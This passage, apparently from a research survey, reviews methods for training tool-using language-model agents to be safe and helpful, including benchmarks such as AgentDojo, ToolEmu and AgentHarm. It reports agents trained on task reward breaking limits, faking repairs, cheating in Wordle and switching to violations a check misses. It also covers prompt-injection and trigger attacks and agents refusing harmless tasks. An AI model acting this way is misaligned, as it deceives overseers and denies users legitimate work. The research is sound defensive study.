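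AgentDojo is a harder test of transfer because the user is honest and the malicious instruction is in content the agent retrieves with a tool. ReDiR cut attack success by 37% on Qwen, 31% on Ministral and 15% on Gemma, far less than on MT-AgentRisk. One likely reason is that the agent should ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task, whereas every attack example in ReDiR's training ends the run. MAGE blocked nearly all of these attacks but made the agents less useful.

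ReDiR's agents refused none of 50 harmless tasks, but with a sample this small, their true refusal rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 6%.

MT-AgentRisk may also be easier than real use in one respect, because every turn in it advances the attack, as Wang and colleagues point out. In ASEval, another agent benchmark, the average run has 6.7 user messages and tool results, of which only 1.8 carry a malicious instruction. To test whether harmless activity would hide an attack from ReDiR, Dai and colleagues inserted up to eight harmless requests before the last message in 30 attacks. The overall attack success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10%. On the ten file-system tasks, the number of successful attacks rose from none to two or three, but ten tasks are too few to tell whether that was chance.

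### Legitimate tasks with hidden risks

In AgentHarm and MT-AgentRisk, the user wants something harmful and the agent should stop. But much of an agent's work is legitimate and easy to do dangerously. In one task from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen2.5-7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and updated the record. Refusing outright would have avoided the risk of a wrong dose but left the patient without the increase.

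ToolEmu scores each agent run separately for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3, so it can test whether an agent is both careful and useful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used it to study what happens when developers train an agent for one and then the other. In chat models, later training often weakens earlier safety training, even when the new data is harmless, so the same was expected for agents.

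Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks, which gave 3,888 recorded runs. A language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness, and Plaut formed pairs for DPO from runs of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. The preferred run was the safer one in one set of pairs, the more helpful one in another, and the one with the higher average of the two scores in a third. Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. Plaut used two judge models, and the judge that scored a model's training data never scored its test runs.

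Four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters went through five training schedules. Plaut expected them to start out safe, but they scored poorly because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, so the main experiment begins with a round of safety training. The table averages the scores over the four models and both judges, at the setting that let training change the models more ($\beta = 0.05$).

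| Training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety training made a large difference. On the metformin task, the trained Qwen model asked the user to confirm the new dose instead of guessing. Later helpfulness training undid little of this. Plaut measures how much of the gain survived as

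$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}},$$

where $S$ is the safety score. A value of 1 means that the second round left the safety gain intact, and 0 means that it wiped the gain out. With the averages in the table, this gives (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) = 0.84. Plaut reports 84% at both settings of $\beta$, with values for individual models between 64% and 105%. The same measure for helpfulness was close to zero, so a later round of safety training cancelled almost all the effect of starting with helpfulness.

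The effects of safety training may have persisted mainly because the helpfulness training that followed was weak, rather than because safety training is durable. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out, and the scores make it hard to dismiss. On its own, helpfulness training barely changed average helpfulness, which was 2.22 before and 2.21 after. In models that had already been through safety training, it raised helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.62, recovering less than a fifth of what safety training had taken away.

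### Why no model became both safe and helpful

Across all the schedules, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. In Plaut's plot of the changes in the two scores, a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both at once gave a result near the same line.

An agent can score 3 for both safety and helpfulness by looking up the missing information before it acts. The training data included runs by models that did well on both, such as GPT-5.1, which averaged about 2.4 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness. Plaut leaves open whether the problem comes from DPO, the amount of data or a real conflict between the two aims. The combined set had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the judge, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 in the other sets.

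The rule for choosing pairs may matter more than their number. Suppose one run completes a task carefully and scores 3 for both safety and helpfulness. A second run refuses the task and scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and a third completes it recklessly and scores 0 and 3. The careful run averages 3, and the other two average 1.5. The difference is less than the required gap of 2, so the combined set doesn't include either comparison with the careful run.

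Under this rule, a rejected run can average at most 1, which means it did badly on safety and helpfulness combined. The combined training could teach a model to avoid such failures, but it never directly compared careful work with an outright refusal or with fully reckless success. The safety-only pairs don't supply the missing comparison with refusals, because a refusal and a careful completion both score 3 for safety. Lowering the required score gap to 1 would include the missing comparisons and would be an easy way to test whether the trade-off comes from the data.

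The trade-off is also less visible in benchmarks that measure safety and usefulness on separate sets of tasks. AgentAlign improved both safety and usefulness for Qwen2.5-7B, but refusing AgentHarm's harmful tasks does not lower the score on its harmless ones. In ToolEmu, both scores come from the same run, usually on a task that the agent ought to complete, so an agent that stops too soon directly lowers its usefulness score.

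### What this means for the order of training

If safety training persists, developers don't have to leave it until last. Plaut's results give some support to that, but little to any particular order. At $\beta = 0.05$, training for safety first gave slightly higher scores on both measures. At $\beta = 0.1$, safety first gave 2.05 for safety and 1.83 for helpfulness, while helpfulness first gave 2.12 and 1.70. The differences are small, and at the second setting each score was higher when training for that aim came last. The choice of training pairs seems more promising than the order of training as a way to avoid the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

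Safety training may not survive a stronger later stage of training. Reinforcement learning for task success can push a model towards breaking rules, as it did with the request limit for Shen's agent. Plaut's second stage was a single pass of DPO that barely changed helpfulness, so we can't infer from it how much safety would remain after training that made an agent much better at its work.

All of these results also come from one benchmark, in which a language model generates the tools' responses and the test tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks. Adapters with four times the rank gave similar results, with persistence of 80% and 92% at the two settings and an $R^2$ of 0.75, so the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of rank. A more demanding test would use a helpfulness stage that clearly raises helpfulness by itself, then measure safety on a second benchmark with working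 tools.

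## Penalising violations anywhere in a run

Reinforcement learning for task success strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including breaking a rule if that helped. One remedy is to check the whole record of a run and subtract a penalty from the reward if the agent broke a rule at any point.

### Search agents trained only to answer correctly

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained four models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen-2.5-32B, to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, and the training questions were harmless.

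The models had already learned to refuse harmful requests in chat, and search training seemed to preserve this. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 91.8 out of 100 for refusal before search training and 92.5 after. When a user asked how to launder money, the search-trained model declined and looked up the consequences of money laundering.

Yang and colleagues then used a short trigger to make the models search before they could refuse. The trigger was either an instruction in the prompt or a few words the researchers wrote at the start of the model's reply. With the trigger, the search-trained Qwen model made three harmful searches in a row, each about a different stage of laundering, while the instruction-tuned model it came from made one safe search and stopped.

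According to the paper, search training cut the safety of the queries by up to 68.6% relative to the instruction-tuned model, but the detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The 68.6% matches the drop in the search-trained Qwen-2.5-7B's own score from 72.3 without the trigger to 22.7 with it, so it mostly measures the trigger's effect. With a trigger, the instruction-tuned model scored only 37.0, while the search-trained model averaged about 30 over the four triggers that forced a search before any refusal. These two figures may come from slightly different set-ups, but they suggest that training lowered the score by closer to 7 points than 50.

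The checkpoints saved during training are better evidence that the training itself did harm. Over 200 steps, both the Qwen and the Llama model answered more questions correctly, while their searches under the trigger became more harmful. A query that closely follows the user's wording probably tends to find the answer to a trivia question, so training rewards it. When the request is harmful, the same habit leads the model to search for exactly what the user asked for.

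To repair the damage, Yang and colleagues penalised an internal sign of harmful searching. They recorded the model's internal representation at the moment it opens a search, averaged it separately for harmful and harmless cases, and took the difference as a direction $\hat d$. During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads each run up to that moment and produces a representation $\hat h$. The reward becomes

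$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\ \hat h \cdot \hat d),$$

with $\lambda = 16$. The penalty applies only when $\hat h$ points towards the harmful side. About 10% of Qwen's harmless training queries did, so the method needed no harmful training data. A value of 0.04 for the product, about the average that the paper reports, costs 0.64, when a correct answer in the right format earns 1.

After training with this penalty, Qwen's queries scored 39.7 under the trigger and Llama's 24.8, compared with 37.0 and 22.5 for the instruction-tuned models. The models answered ordinary questions about as well as before, and a penalty on a random direction had no effect. The method therefore undid the damage from search training but did not make the models safe, since 39.7 lies between "very harmful" and "moderately harmful" on the judge's scale. Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only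 once and tested the repair against the same trigger that had exposed the problem.

*SafeSearch* (2025) rewards safe and useful final answers and adds a safety score for each search query. *COMPASS* (2026) criticises this design for leaving the agent's other actions unchecked.

Training on task reward does not always weaken safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards improved reasoning without weakening safety, and gives a theoretical argument for this under certain assumptions. The two findings are compatible if the loss of safety depends on whether unsafe behaviour earns reward. A search agent gains reward by repeating the user's request word for word, whereas a model solving a logic puzzle gains nothing by becoming more willing to help with fraud.

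### Tasks where breaking a rule earns more

Shen builds tasks in which unsafe behaviour is certain to pay. Each task meets two conditions. The agent can reach the basic goal without breaking any rule, and the best run that breaks a rule scores higher than the best run that breaks none. If $C$ is the set of compliant runs and $V(\tau)$ is the score of run $\tau$ above a fixed baseline, the conditions are

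$$V(\tau_c) \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } \tau_c \in C \text{ that meets the goal}, \qquad \max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau).$$

The first condition excludes tasks with no permitted route, like those in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*.

To confirm that a task qualifies, Shen carries out one compliant and one violating solution with the same tools the agent will have, and separately calculates an upper limit on what any compliant run could score. Shen keeps the task only if the violating solution scores above that limit. Shen can also use the limit to count "profitable" violations, which are runs that break a rule and score above the limit. Other violations gain little or nothing but still count as violations.

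The check covers the whole history because a later step can hide an earlier breach. In a software task, an agent might publish a program with a test report for an older version, then rerun the tests and update the report. The final state looks correct, but the agent still published without valid evidence.

Violations can increase task reward in two ways. In the resource tasks, such as the one with the request allowance, breaking the limit lets the agent do more real work. In the software repair tasks, breaking a rule lets the agent report success without doing the repairs. After training on task reward alone, the agent broke a rule in all 48 attempts at the repair tasks, up from one before training. Its score rose, but the share of repairs it made fell from 0.926 to 0.208, even when it had full permission.

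### How large the penalty must be

Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any run that contains a violation:

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda I(\tau).$$

Here $I(\tau)$ is 1 if the agent broke a rule anywhere in the run and 0 if it did not. Write $V_c^*$ for the best compliant score and $V_s^*$ for the best violating score. The penalty leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second to $V_s^* - \lambda$. The compliant run is therefore the better one when $V_c^* > V_s^* - \lambda$, which means

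$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*.$$

If the best violating run scores 0.95 and the best compliant run scores 0.70, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the violating run to 0.75, which is still the higher score. A penalty of 0.25, the gap between them, makes the two runs tie. A penalty of 1, the value Shen uses, lowers the violating run to −0.05.

This condition compares only the best possible runs, and a model early in training performs far worse than either. Suppose an agent averages a task reward of 0.70 and breaks a rule in 27% of runs, mostly by mistake. Its expected reward is $0.70 - 0.27\lambda$, which falls below zero once $\lambda$ passes about 2.6. If an agent that does nothing scores zero, doing nothing then earns more than continuing as before. The agent could also learn to work more carefully, but it may learn to do nothing first.

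When Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents with a penalty but no reward for success, task success fell to zero in every repeat. They call this the inaction trap. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on harmful requests, with their penalty and no task reward, the model either stopped searching or sent the single word "query" to the search engine.

*FAITH* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for high-dimensional systems, describes methods that learn $\lambda$ together with the policy instead of fixing it in advance. In outline, they raise $\lambda$ while the agent breaks the rules too often and lower it once the agent complies. This avoids guessing the gap, but as *FAITH* points out, safety and task progress still compete within one objective.

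### When the check misses violations

Shen builds the rules into the software that runs each task, so the check detects every breach of those rules. Suppose a check in ordinary use detects only a fifth of violations. The expected penalty is then $0.2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the violation from the example is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 on average, which is more than the 0.70 for honest behaviour. For compliance to be the better choice, $\lambda$ must exceed 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25.

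False alarms raise the threshold further. If the check also flags 5% of compliant runs, the honest score falls by $0.05\lambda$, and the condition becomes $(0.2 - 0.05)\lambda > 0.25$, or $\lambda > 1.67$.

With standard GRPO, a larger penalty may not help at all, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. Imagine eight attempts at one task, of which seven comply and score 0.70 and one violates and scores 0.95. If the check misses the violation, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. If the check catches it, the advantage is −2.65 for any $\lambda$ above 0.25. With a fifth of violations caught, the average is

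$$0.8 \times 2.65 - 0.2 \times 2.65 = +1.59,$$

so training encourages the violation however large $\lambda$ is. The check would have to catch more than half of such violations to reverse this. Without that division, as in SaFeR-Steer, the threshold is again 1.25.

These figures assume that the check misses violations at random. A real check is more likely to catch one kind of violation reliably and miss another kind every time. The agent can then switch to the kind the check misses, and no value of $\lambda$ will deter it from doing so.

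### What the penalty changed

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO from the same starting model, once on task reward alone and once with the penalty. The test used 24 request-allowance tasks, each with a restricted version that set a low limit and an authorised version that set a higher one. Both versions had the same jobs, tools and scoring. Each model attempted each version twice, giving 48 attempts per condition.

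| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: any violation (%) | 27.1 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| Restricted: profitable violation (%) | 12.5 | 70.8 | 0 |
| Restricted: safe completion (%) | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| Restricted: verified work (0–1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Authorised: verified work (0–1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Authorised: lawful use of the extra allowance (%) | 68.8 | 100 | 93.8 |

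Under the low limit, the model trained with the penalty did much less work than the one trained on task reward alone, as expected, because much of the other model's extra work came from requests it had no permission to make. The authorised tasks are a better test of lost usefulness, and there the penalty reduced work by only about three points. On one task, the penalised model made 9 requests to the external service under the low limit and 17 under the high one, which raised its work from 0.708 to 1, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service. It still broke the limit in 4 of 48 restricted attempts. None of these violations was profitable, but with only 48 attempts, the true rate of profitable violations could be small rather than zero.

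The penalty worked less well on the repair tasks. A model trained on them with the penalty broke no rules in 48 restricted attempts and did far more real repair than the model trained on task reward alone. But with full permission it scored 0.813, below the untrained model's 0.926.

Li and Shi also penalise violations, but they attach the penalty to the offending action instead of the whole run. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a Qwen3-4B agent trained only on success averaged 3.71 harmful actions per run, such as deleting files it should have left alone. With the penalty it averaged 0.66, and its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per run, so it had not become passive. Because the agent completed few tasks either way, about 10% with the penalty and 12% without, the experiment shows little about how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's completion rate.

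In their simpler simulated tasks, Li and Shi found the penalty unreliable, even when combined with a reward for success. They got consistent results only when they also rewarded the compliant action and added a few scripted examples of it. Shen used neither. The difference may be that Shen's agent already complied in nearly three quarters of its attempts before training, so GRPO had plenty of compliant runs to reinforce. If an agent never checks a customer's identity before making a change, there are no compliant runs to reinforce until it is given examples.

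### Rare conflicts and late repairs

In an ordinary training set, only some tasks would reward a violation. Shen tested the effect of such a mix by combining restricted tasks with authorised ones, where the same actions break no rule, and training on task reward alone. When reward conflicted with a rule in a quarter of the tasks, 18.8% of restricted request-allowance attempts ended in a profitable violation, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training when every task had such a conflict.

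The smaller share only delayed the problem. After 128 updates, the model trained on the quarter mixture committed profitable violations in 97.9% of restricted attempts at the request task and 83.3% at a second resource task. By then it had made 2,048 training attempts, only about 512 of them on tasks with a conflict. At the earlier test, its safe completion rate was 70.8%, close to the untrained model's 72.9%, so a developer who stopped testing then would have seen little sign of trouble. By the end it performed perfectly on authorised tasks, which would have looked like success.

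Adding the penalty after a model has learned to violate works less well. Shen took one model trained on task reward and continued its training both with and without the penalty. In the table, Workshop is the allocation task in a different setting.

| Task | Any violation, no penalty (%) | Any violation, with penalty (%) | Authorised work, no penalty | Authorised work, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
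| Resource allocation | 89.6 | 64.6 | 0.661 | 0.767 |
| Request allowance | 91.7 | 70.8 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Workshop | 95.8 | 72.9 | 0.678 | 0.734 |

The penalty lowered violations in every case with little loss of authorised work, but the repaired models still broke a rule in at least about two thirds of their restricted attempts. The model that had the penalty from the start broke a rule in 8.3% of its restricted attempts.

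One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If 92% of attempts contain a violation and the attempts are independent, every attempt contains a violation in about half of all groups of eight, since $0.917^8 \approx 0.50$. In those groups the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and cancels out. The update then favours whichever attempt did the most work, which may be the one that exceeded the limit furthest. At the untrained model's violation rate of 27%, only about 8% of groups would be all violating or all compliant. Attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so such uniform groups are probably more common than these figures in both cases.

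Scripted examples of compliance, like those of Li and Shi, might speed up the repair by putting some compliant runs into every group. Including the penalty from the first update would take less compute. Plaut's results with DPO give some hope that a model trained that way would stay compliant through a later stage of task-only training, but Shen does not report an experiment that trains with the penalty first and on the task alone afterward.

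### New limits, new rules and new tasks

Shen next tested agents that had trained only on the two resource tasks. The first test changed the size of the request limit and its wording in the instructions. In 288 restricted attempts, the untrained model committed 10 profitable violations, the model trained on task reward committed 135, and the model trained with the penalty committed 1. Shen then replaced the overall limit with a separate one for each account, a rule the agents had not seen in training. Out of 96 attempts, the untrained model committed at least one violation in 33, the model trained on task reward in 78, and the model trained with the penalty in 15.

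The release tasks are further from the training data. The agent processes data, prepares a file, tests it, gets approval and publishes it. Partway through, the owner changes the testing rule or the terms of approval, so the agent needs a new report or a new approval even though the file is correct. In one example, both trained agents produced the right file. The agent trained on task reward published it under an approval that the owner had replaced, while the other reran the test and got the new approval before publishing.

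| Restricted test | Safe completion before training (%) | Task reward only (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence rules | 67.2 | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| The same, in a warehouse | 77.1 | 52.1 | 87.5 |
| The same, in financial settlement | 56.3 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| The same, in manufacturing | 58.3 | 35.4 | 83.3 |
| The same, in public services | 27.1 | 33.3 | 45.8 |
| Changing evidence rules and changing permissions | 42.2 | 45.3 | 56.3 |

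The paper emphasises the rise from 53.1% to 89.1%, which compares the two trained models. Part of that gap exists because training on task reward lowered the score. The model trained with the penalty scored 22 points higher than the untrained model, still a large gain on rules absent from training.

The results in the last two rows are much weaker. When permission to use an outside vendor also changed during the task, the model trained with the penalty still broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts. It committed 17 profitable violations, only slightly fewer than the 20 by the model trained on task reward. In the public-service setting, more than half of its attempts were unsafe, although only the descriptions and tool names differed from the warehouse task. Some of what the agent learned evidently depended on how the task was presented.

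Transfer from software repair to resource allocation was weaker still. On new allocation tasks, the model trained with the penalty on repair broke a limit in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the untrained model. The model trained on task reward did so in 46, so the penalty here mostly prevented training from making violations more frequent.

Cheating also transfers to new tasks. Shen tested the model trained on the repair tasks with task reward alone on 25 tasks from an outside set of games, and 68% of its attempts were flagged as cheating, compared with 32% for the untrained model. In Wordle, the trained model submitted only the first three letters of a word, and a flaw in the game's software filled in the rest from the hidden answer. Shen chose these 25 tasks as illustrations, so the percentages do not apply to the whole set of games.

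### Where the method applies

All of Shen's training used one 4-billion-parameter model, with a single trained version per condition. Repeated tests on many tasks show how consistently each trained model behaves, but not how much the results would vary across training runs. Shen also leaves open whether a larger model would begin with fewer violations or find subtler ones.

The tasks were also built so that a program could recognise every violation. A program can check requests against a limit, or the version number on a report against the version of a file, but it can't easily decide whether an agent shared more of a client's correspondence than the job required. A language model could judge such cases, but Li and Shi advise against learned judges because the agent could learn to exploit their mistakes.

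Even with a perfect check, a single flag for the whole run gives the agent no reason to stop after its first violation. Once it has exceeded the limit by one request, it has already lost $\lambda$, and ten more requests add no further penalty but still earn reward for the work they complete. A separate penalty for each violation would remove that incentive and identify which steps to discourage. But over a long run, the penalties could add up until an agent that makes occasional mistakes gets a higher total reward by not starting the task.

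## Comparing whole runs and crediting single steps

A penalty on a whole run doesn't identify which step the agent should change. Suppose an agent attempts a file-management task four times and takes 40 steps each time. Two runs earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0 because each contains one forbidden deletion. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the good runs an advantage of +1 and the failed runs −1. Every step in a run gets the same advantage, as *GEAR* (2026) explains. Training therefore discourages the 39 sound steps in each failed run as strongly as the deletion. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

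Some of the misplaced blame cancels out. If all four runs begin by listing the directory, that step gets +1 twice and −1 twice, while the deletion gets −1 both times it occurs. But agents seldom repeat a step exactly, so the cancelling takes many runs. *SWE-MeM* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that GRPO can also reward a bad action because the run as a whole succeeded. Its method leaves some of these steps out of the update.

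Longer runs make these problems worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, explains that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions. If the useful signal comes from one decisive step, a 200-step task needs about five times as many attempts as a 40-step task to give an equally clear signal. Successful runs also become rare. If 87% of runs contain a violation, as in the earlier example of 200 steps at 1% risk each, more than half of all groups of four would contain only failed runs, and the model would learn nothing from them.

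*My FAULT* (2026) tested how well training methods assign blame to the step that made a run fail. A language model read 300 failed training runs and marked the earliest step in each whose correction would probably have prevented the failure. GRPO, which gives every step equal credit, picked out the marked step about as well as chance. GiGPO, a variant that compares actions taken from the same state in different runs, concentrated its credit on fewer steps but rarely on the marked one. The paper's own method, which penalises only the steps named in a verified diagnosis, did best, though the marked steps it was scored against were a language model's judgments.

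### Ranking runs against each other

A single score can also rank whole runs badly. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called MOSAIC. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction to log in to a site and send data. In one run the agent refuses at once, in a second it opens the login page before refusing, in a third it enters the password before refusing, and in a fourth it carries out the whole instruction. The table compares two scores for each run, one based only on whether the agent refused in the end and the other on how many of the other runs it beats.

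| Run | Final score | Advantage | Comparisons won | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 1 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| Opens the login page, then refuses | 1 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Enters the password, then refuses | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Completes the harmful task | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training on the final score encourages entering the password and then refusing as much as refusing at once, while training on comparisons discourages the late refusal. Shen's history-based penalty would also penalize entering the password, but it deducts the same amount from every run with a violation, however serious the violation is.

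In MOSAIC, a judge model, GPT-4o, reads two complete runs of the same task and picks the safer and more appropriate one, or declares a tie. Each group has four runs, and a run's alignment reward is the sum of its results against the other three:

$$r_{\text{align}}(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j),$$

where $P$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Up to 2 more points reward correct formatting, and a penalty applies to any turn longer than 400 tokens. GRPO then uses the total. The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the group, from 6 for four runs to 28 for eight.

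The agent works in a fixed loop. It writes a plan, may write a separate safety check, and then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. Refusal is also a tool call, which takes a written reason and ends the run, so the agent learns to refuse the same way it learns to choose tools, and the record shows exactly where it stopped. The agent also learns when a safety check is worth writing, since the prompt makes the check optional.

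Comparing runs ranks them more accurately but doesn't change how credit is assigned to the steps in a run. GRPO still gives every step the run's advantage, so in the run that entered the password, the sound steps before that also lose credit.

The ranking also depends on how well the judge scores the runs. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a summary of research on sound-frequency therapy. One run found a research file and summarised it, one refused because the subject was medical, and two answered from memory. The judge's instructions forbid refusing harmless tasks, yet the refusal received a reward of 2, compared with 2.5 for the file search and 1 and 0.5 for the answers from memory. If we ignore formatting and length, the refusal gets an advantage of +0.63, so training on these four runs would teach the agent to refuse a harmless question.

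The judge also chose the run presented first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order, so the bias favours no kind of run on average, but it still adds noise. A 60–40 split would result if position alone decided a fifth of the comparisons.

### What MOSAIC changed

Agarwal and colleagues trained three open models on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments, with at most 20 turns per run. They tested on other benchmarks, including AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, which plants malicious instructions either in the user's message (direct injection) or in what a tool returns (indirect injection). Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

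| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harm score (0–1) | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks refused (%) | 74 → 87 | 86 → 89 | 94 → 88 |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks refused (%) | 13 → 15 | 13 → 23 | 43 → 19 |
| AgentHarm: score on harmless tasks not refused (0–1) | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| Security Bench: direct injection success (%) | 55 → 42 | 46 → 29 | 19 → 28 |
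| Security Bench: indirect injection success (%) | 40 → 33 | 46 → 43 | 28 → 39 |
| Security Bench: harmless tasks completed (%) | 90 → 84 | 44 → 85 | 78 → 91 |

The paper's headline 50% cut in harm applies only to Qwen2.5. Phi-4 did worse on every safety measure in the table and became much more likely to do harmless tasks. Agarwal and colleagues say the method corrected each model's main fault. A simpler reading is that training pulled all three models towards the balance that the judge scores highest. Their refusal rates on harmful tasks started at 74%, 86% and 94% and ended within two percentage points of each other.

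Safety checks probably explain little of Qwen3's improvement, because after training it wrote one on only 0.1% of turns, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5. Its turns on harmless AgentHarm tasks became much shorter, falling from an average of 1,172 tokens to 262. The length penalty takes 2 points off a 1,200-token turn, as much as losing two comparisons, so it may explain much of the jump in completed tasks. Qwen3 did better work on AgentHarm's harmless tasks but also refused more of them, so its average score fell from about 0.57 to 0.54 if refusals count as zero.

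The gains carried over to two different benchmarks. On PrivacyLens, which tests whether an agent reveals private information while using tools, the leakage rate fell from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4, though Phi-4 also became less helpful. On the basic multi-turn tasks in BFCL, a test of ordinary tool use, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 28.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the loop and the refusal tool, without any training. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07 and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06, both lower than any trained model's score. But they refused 19% and 24% of harmless tasks, respectively. The paper's claim that small trained models outperform these larger ones holds only when the larger ones have no refusal tool. The version of *Learning When to Act or Refuse* on the ICML site adds a fourth trained model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking,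 and its abstract has the same headline figures.

### Whether the comparisons made the difference

Two further training experiments on Qwen2.5-7B each removed one part of the method. The first removed the separate safety check, leaving one block for all the agent's reasoning. The second scored each run by itself instead of comparing runs.

| Training | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Direct injection success (%) | Indirect injection success (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
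|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 74 | 55 | 40 | 90 |
| No separate safety check | 0.12 | 59 | 49 | 24 | 94 |
| Single score for each run | 0.14 | 79 | 51 | 44 | 89 |
| Full MOSAIC | 0.09 | 87 | 42 | 33 | 84 |

Comparisons beat the single score on every safety measure here, but the single score had only two values, "appropriate" and "inappropriate". It could not rank an early refusal above a late one, even if the judge noticed the difference, and GRPO could learn nothing about safety from a group in which all four runs got the same verdict. The experiment shows that a ranking is better than a yes-or-no verdict, but it did not test whether a ranking is better than a graded score. *RUBAS* (2026) uses a graded score. It gives each complete run separate ratings for its choice of tools, the arguments it passes to them, its replies and its helpfulness, and reports that this structure contributed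 to better safety.

The evidence for a separate safety check is mixed. Without the check, the agent refused far fewer harmful tasks, but it resisted indirect injection better and completed more harmless tasks on Agent Security Bench. Agarwal and colleagues write that removing the check raises attack success on that benchmark, but this was true only for direct injection.

None of these measures records the step at which an agent stopped. Agent Security Bench ends a run as soon as the agent follows the planted instruction, so a late refusal cannot occur there. The argument that comparisons teach agents to refuse earlier therefore relies on how the reward works and on lower harm overall. Counting the harmful steps each agent took before refusing would test that claim directly.

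### A fixed reward for each category

An older design specifies the right behaviour in advance instead of using a judge to assess whole runs. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) classify user requests and tools as benign, malicious or sensitive. An agent should carry out a benign request, refuse a malicious one, and ask for confirmation when a request is innocent but the action is risky, such as deleting files. If a tool returns hidden instructions, the agent should alert the user and wait for an answer.

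Training takes place in a sandbox, a simulated environment where mistakes do no damage. When the agent calls a tool, the sandbox pauses the model, runs the tool and returns the result. When the agent asks for confirmation, the sandbox answers yes or no at random. Each category has its own rule:

- For a benign request, the agent earns the reward by making a valid tool call without asking for confirmation.
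- For a malicious request, it must call no tool, and a classifier must recognise its reply as a refusal.
- For a sensitive request or a malicious tool output, it must ask, then act only if the answer is yes.

The category reward is multiplied by a formatting check, so a badly formatted run gets zero reward. The table shows results for the version trained on both user and tool threats. Higher scores are better except on InjecAgent, a public test that uses instructions hidden in tool outputs.

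| Test | 7B model, before → after | 14B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Their own malicious requests | 0.9 → 99.9 | 5.6 → 99.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 15.3 → 50.1 | 31.9 → 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is better) | 36.8 → 28.3 | 12.4 → 3.0 |
| Their own harmless tasks | 56.0 → 92.5 | 75.0 → 94.6 |
| BFCL | 95.3 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live | 75.2 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 42.2 |

Sha and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness can improve together. Their own tests, which follow the same categories as the training data, support this, but the 14B model lost about 30 points on public tests of tool use. Adding tool threats to training also weakened the defence against user threats. The 14B model scored 88.8 on Agent-SafetyBench after training on user threats alone, twice its score after training on both.

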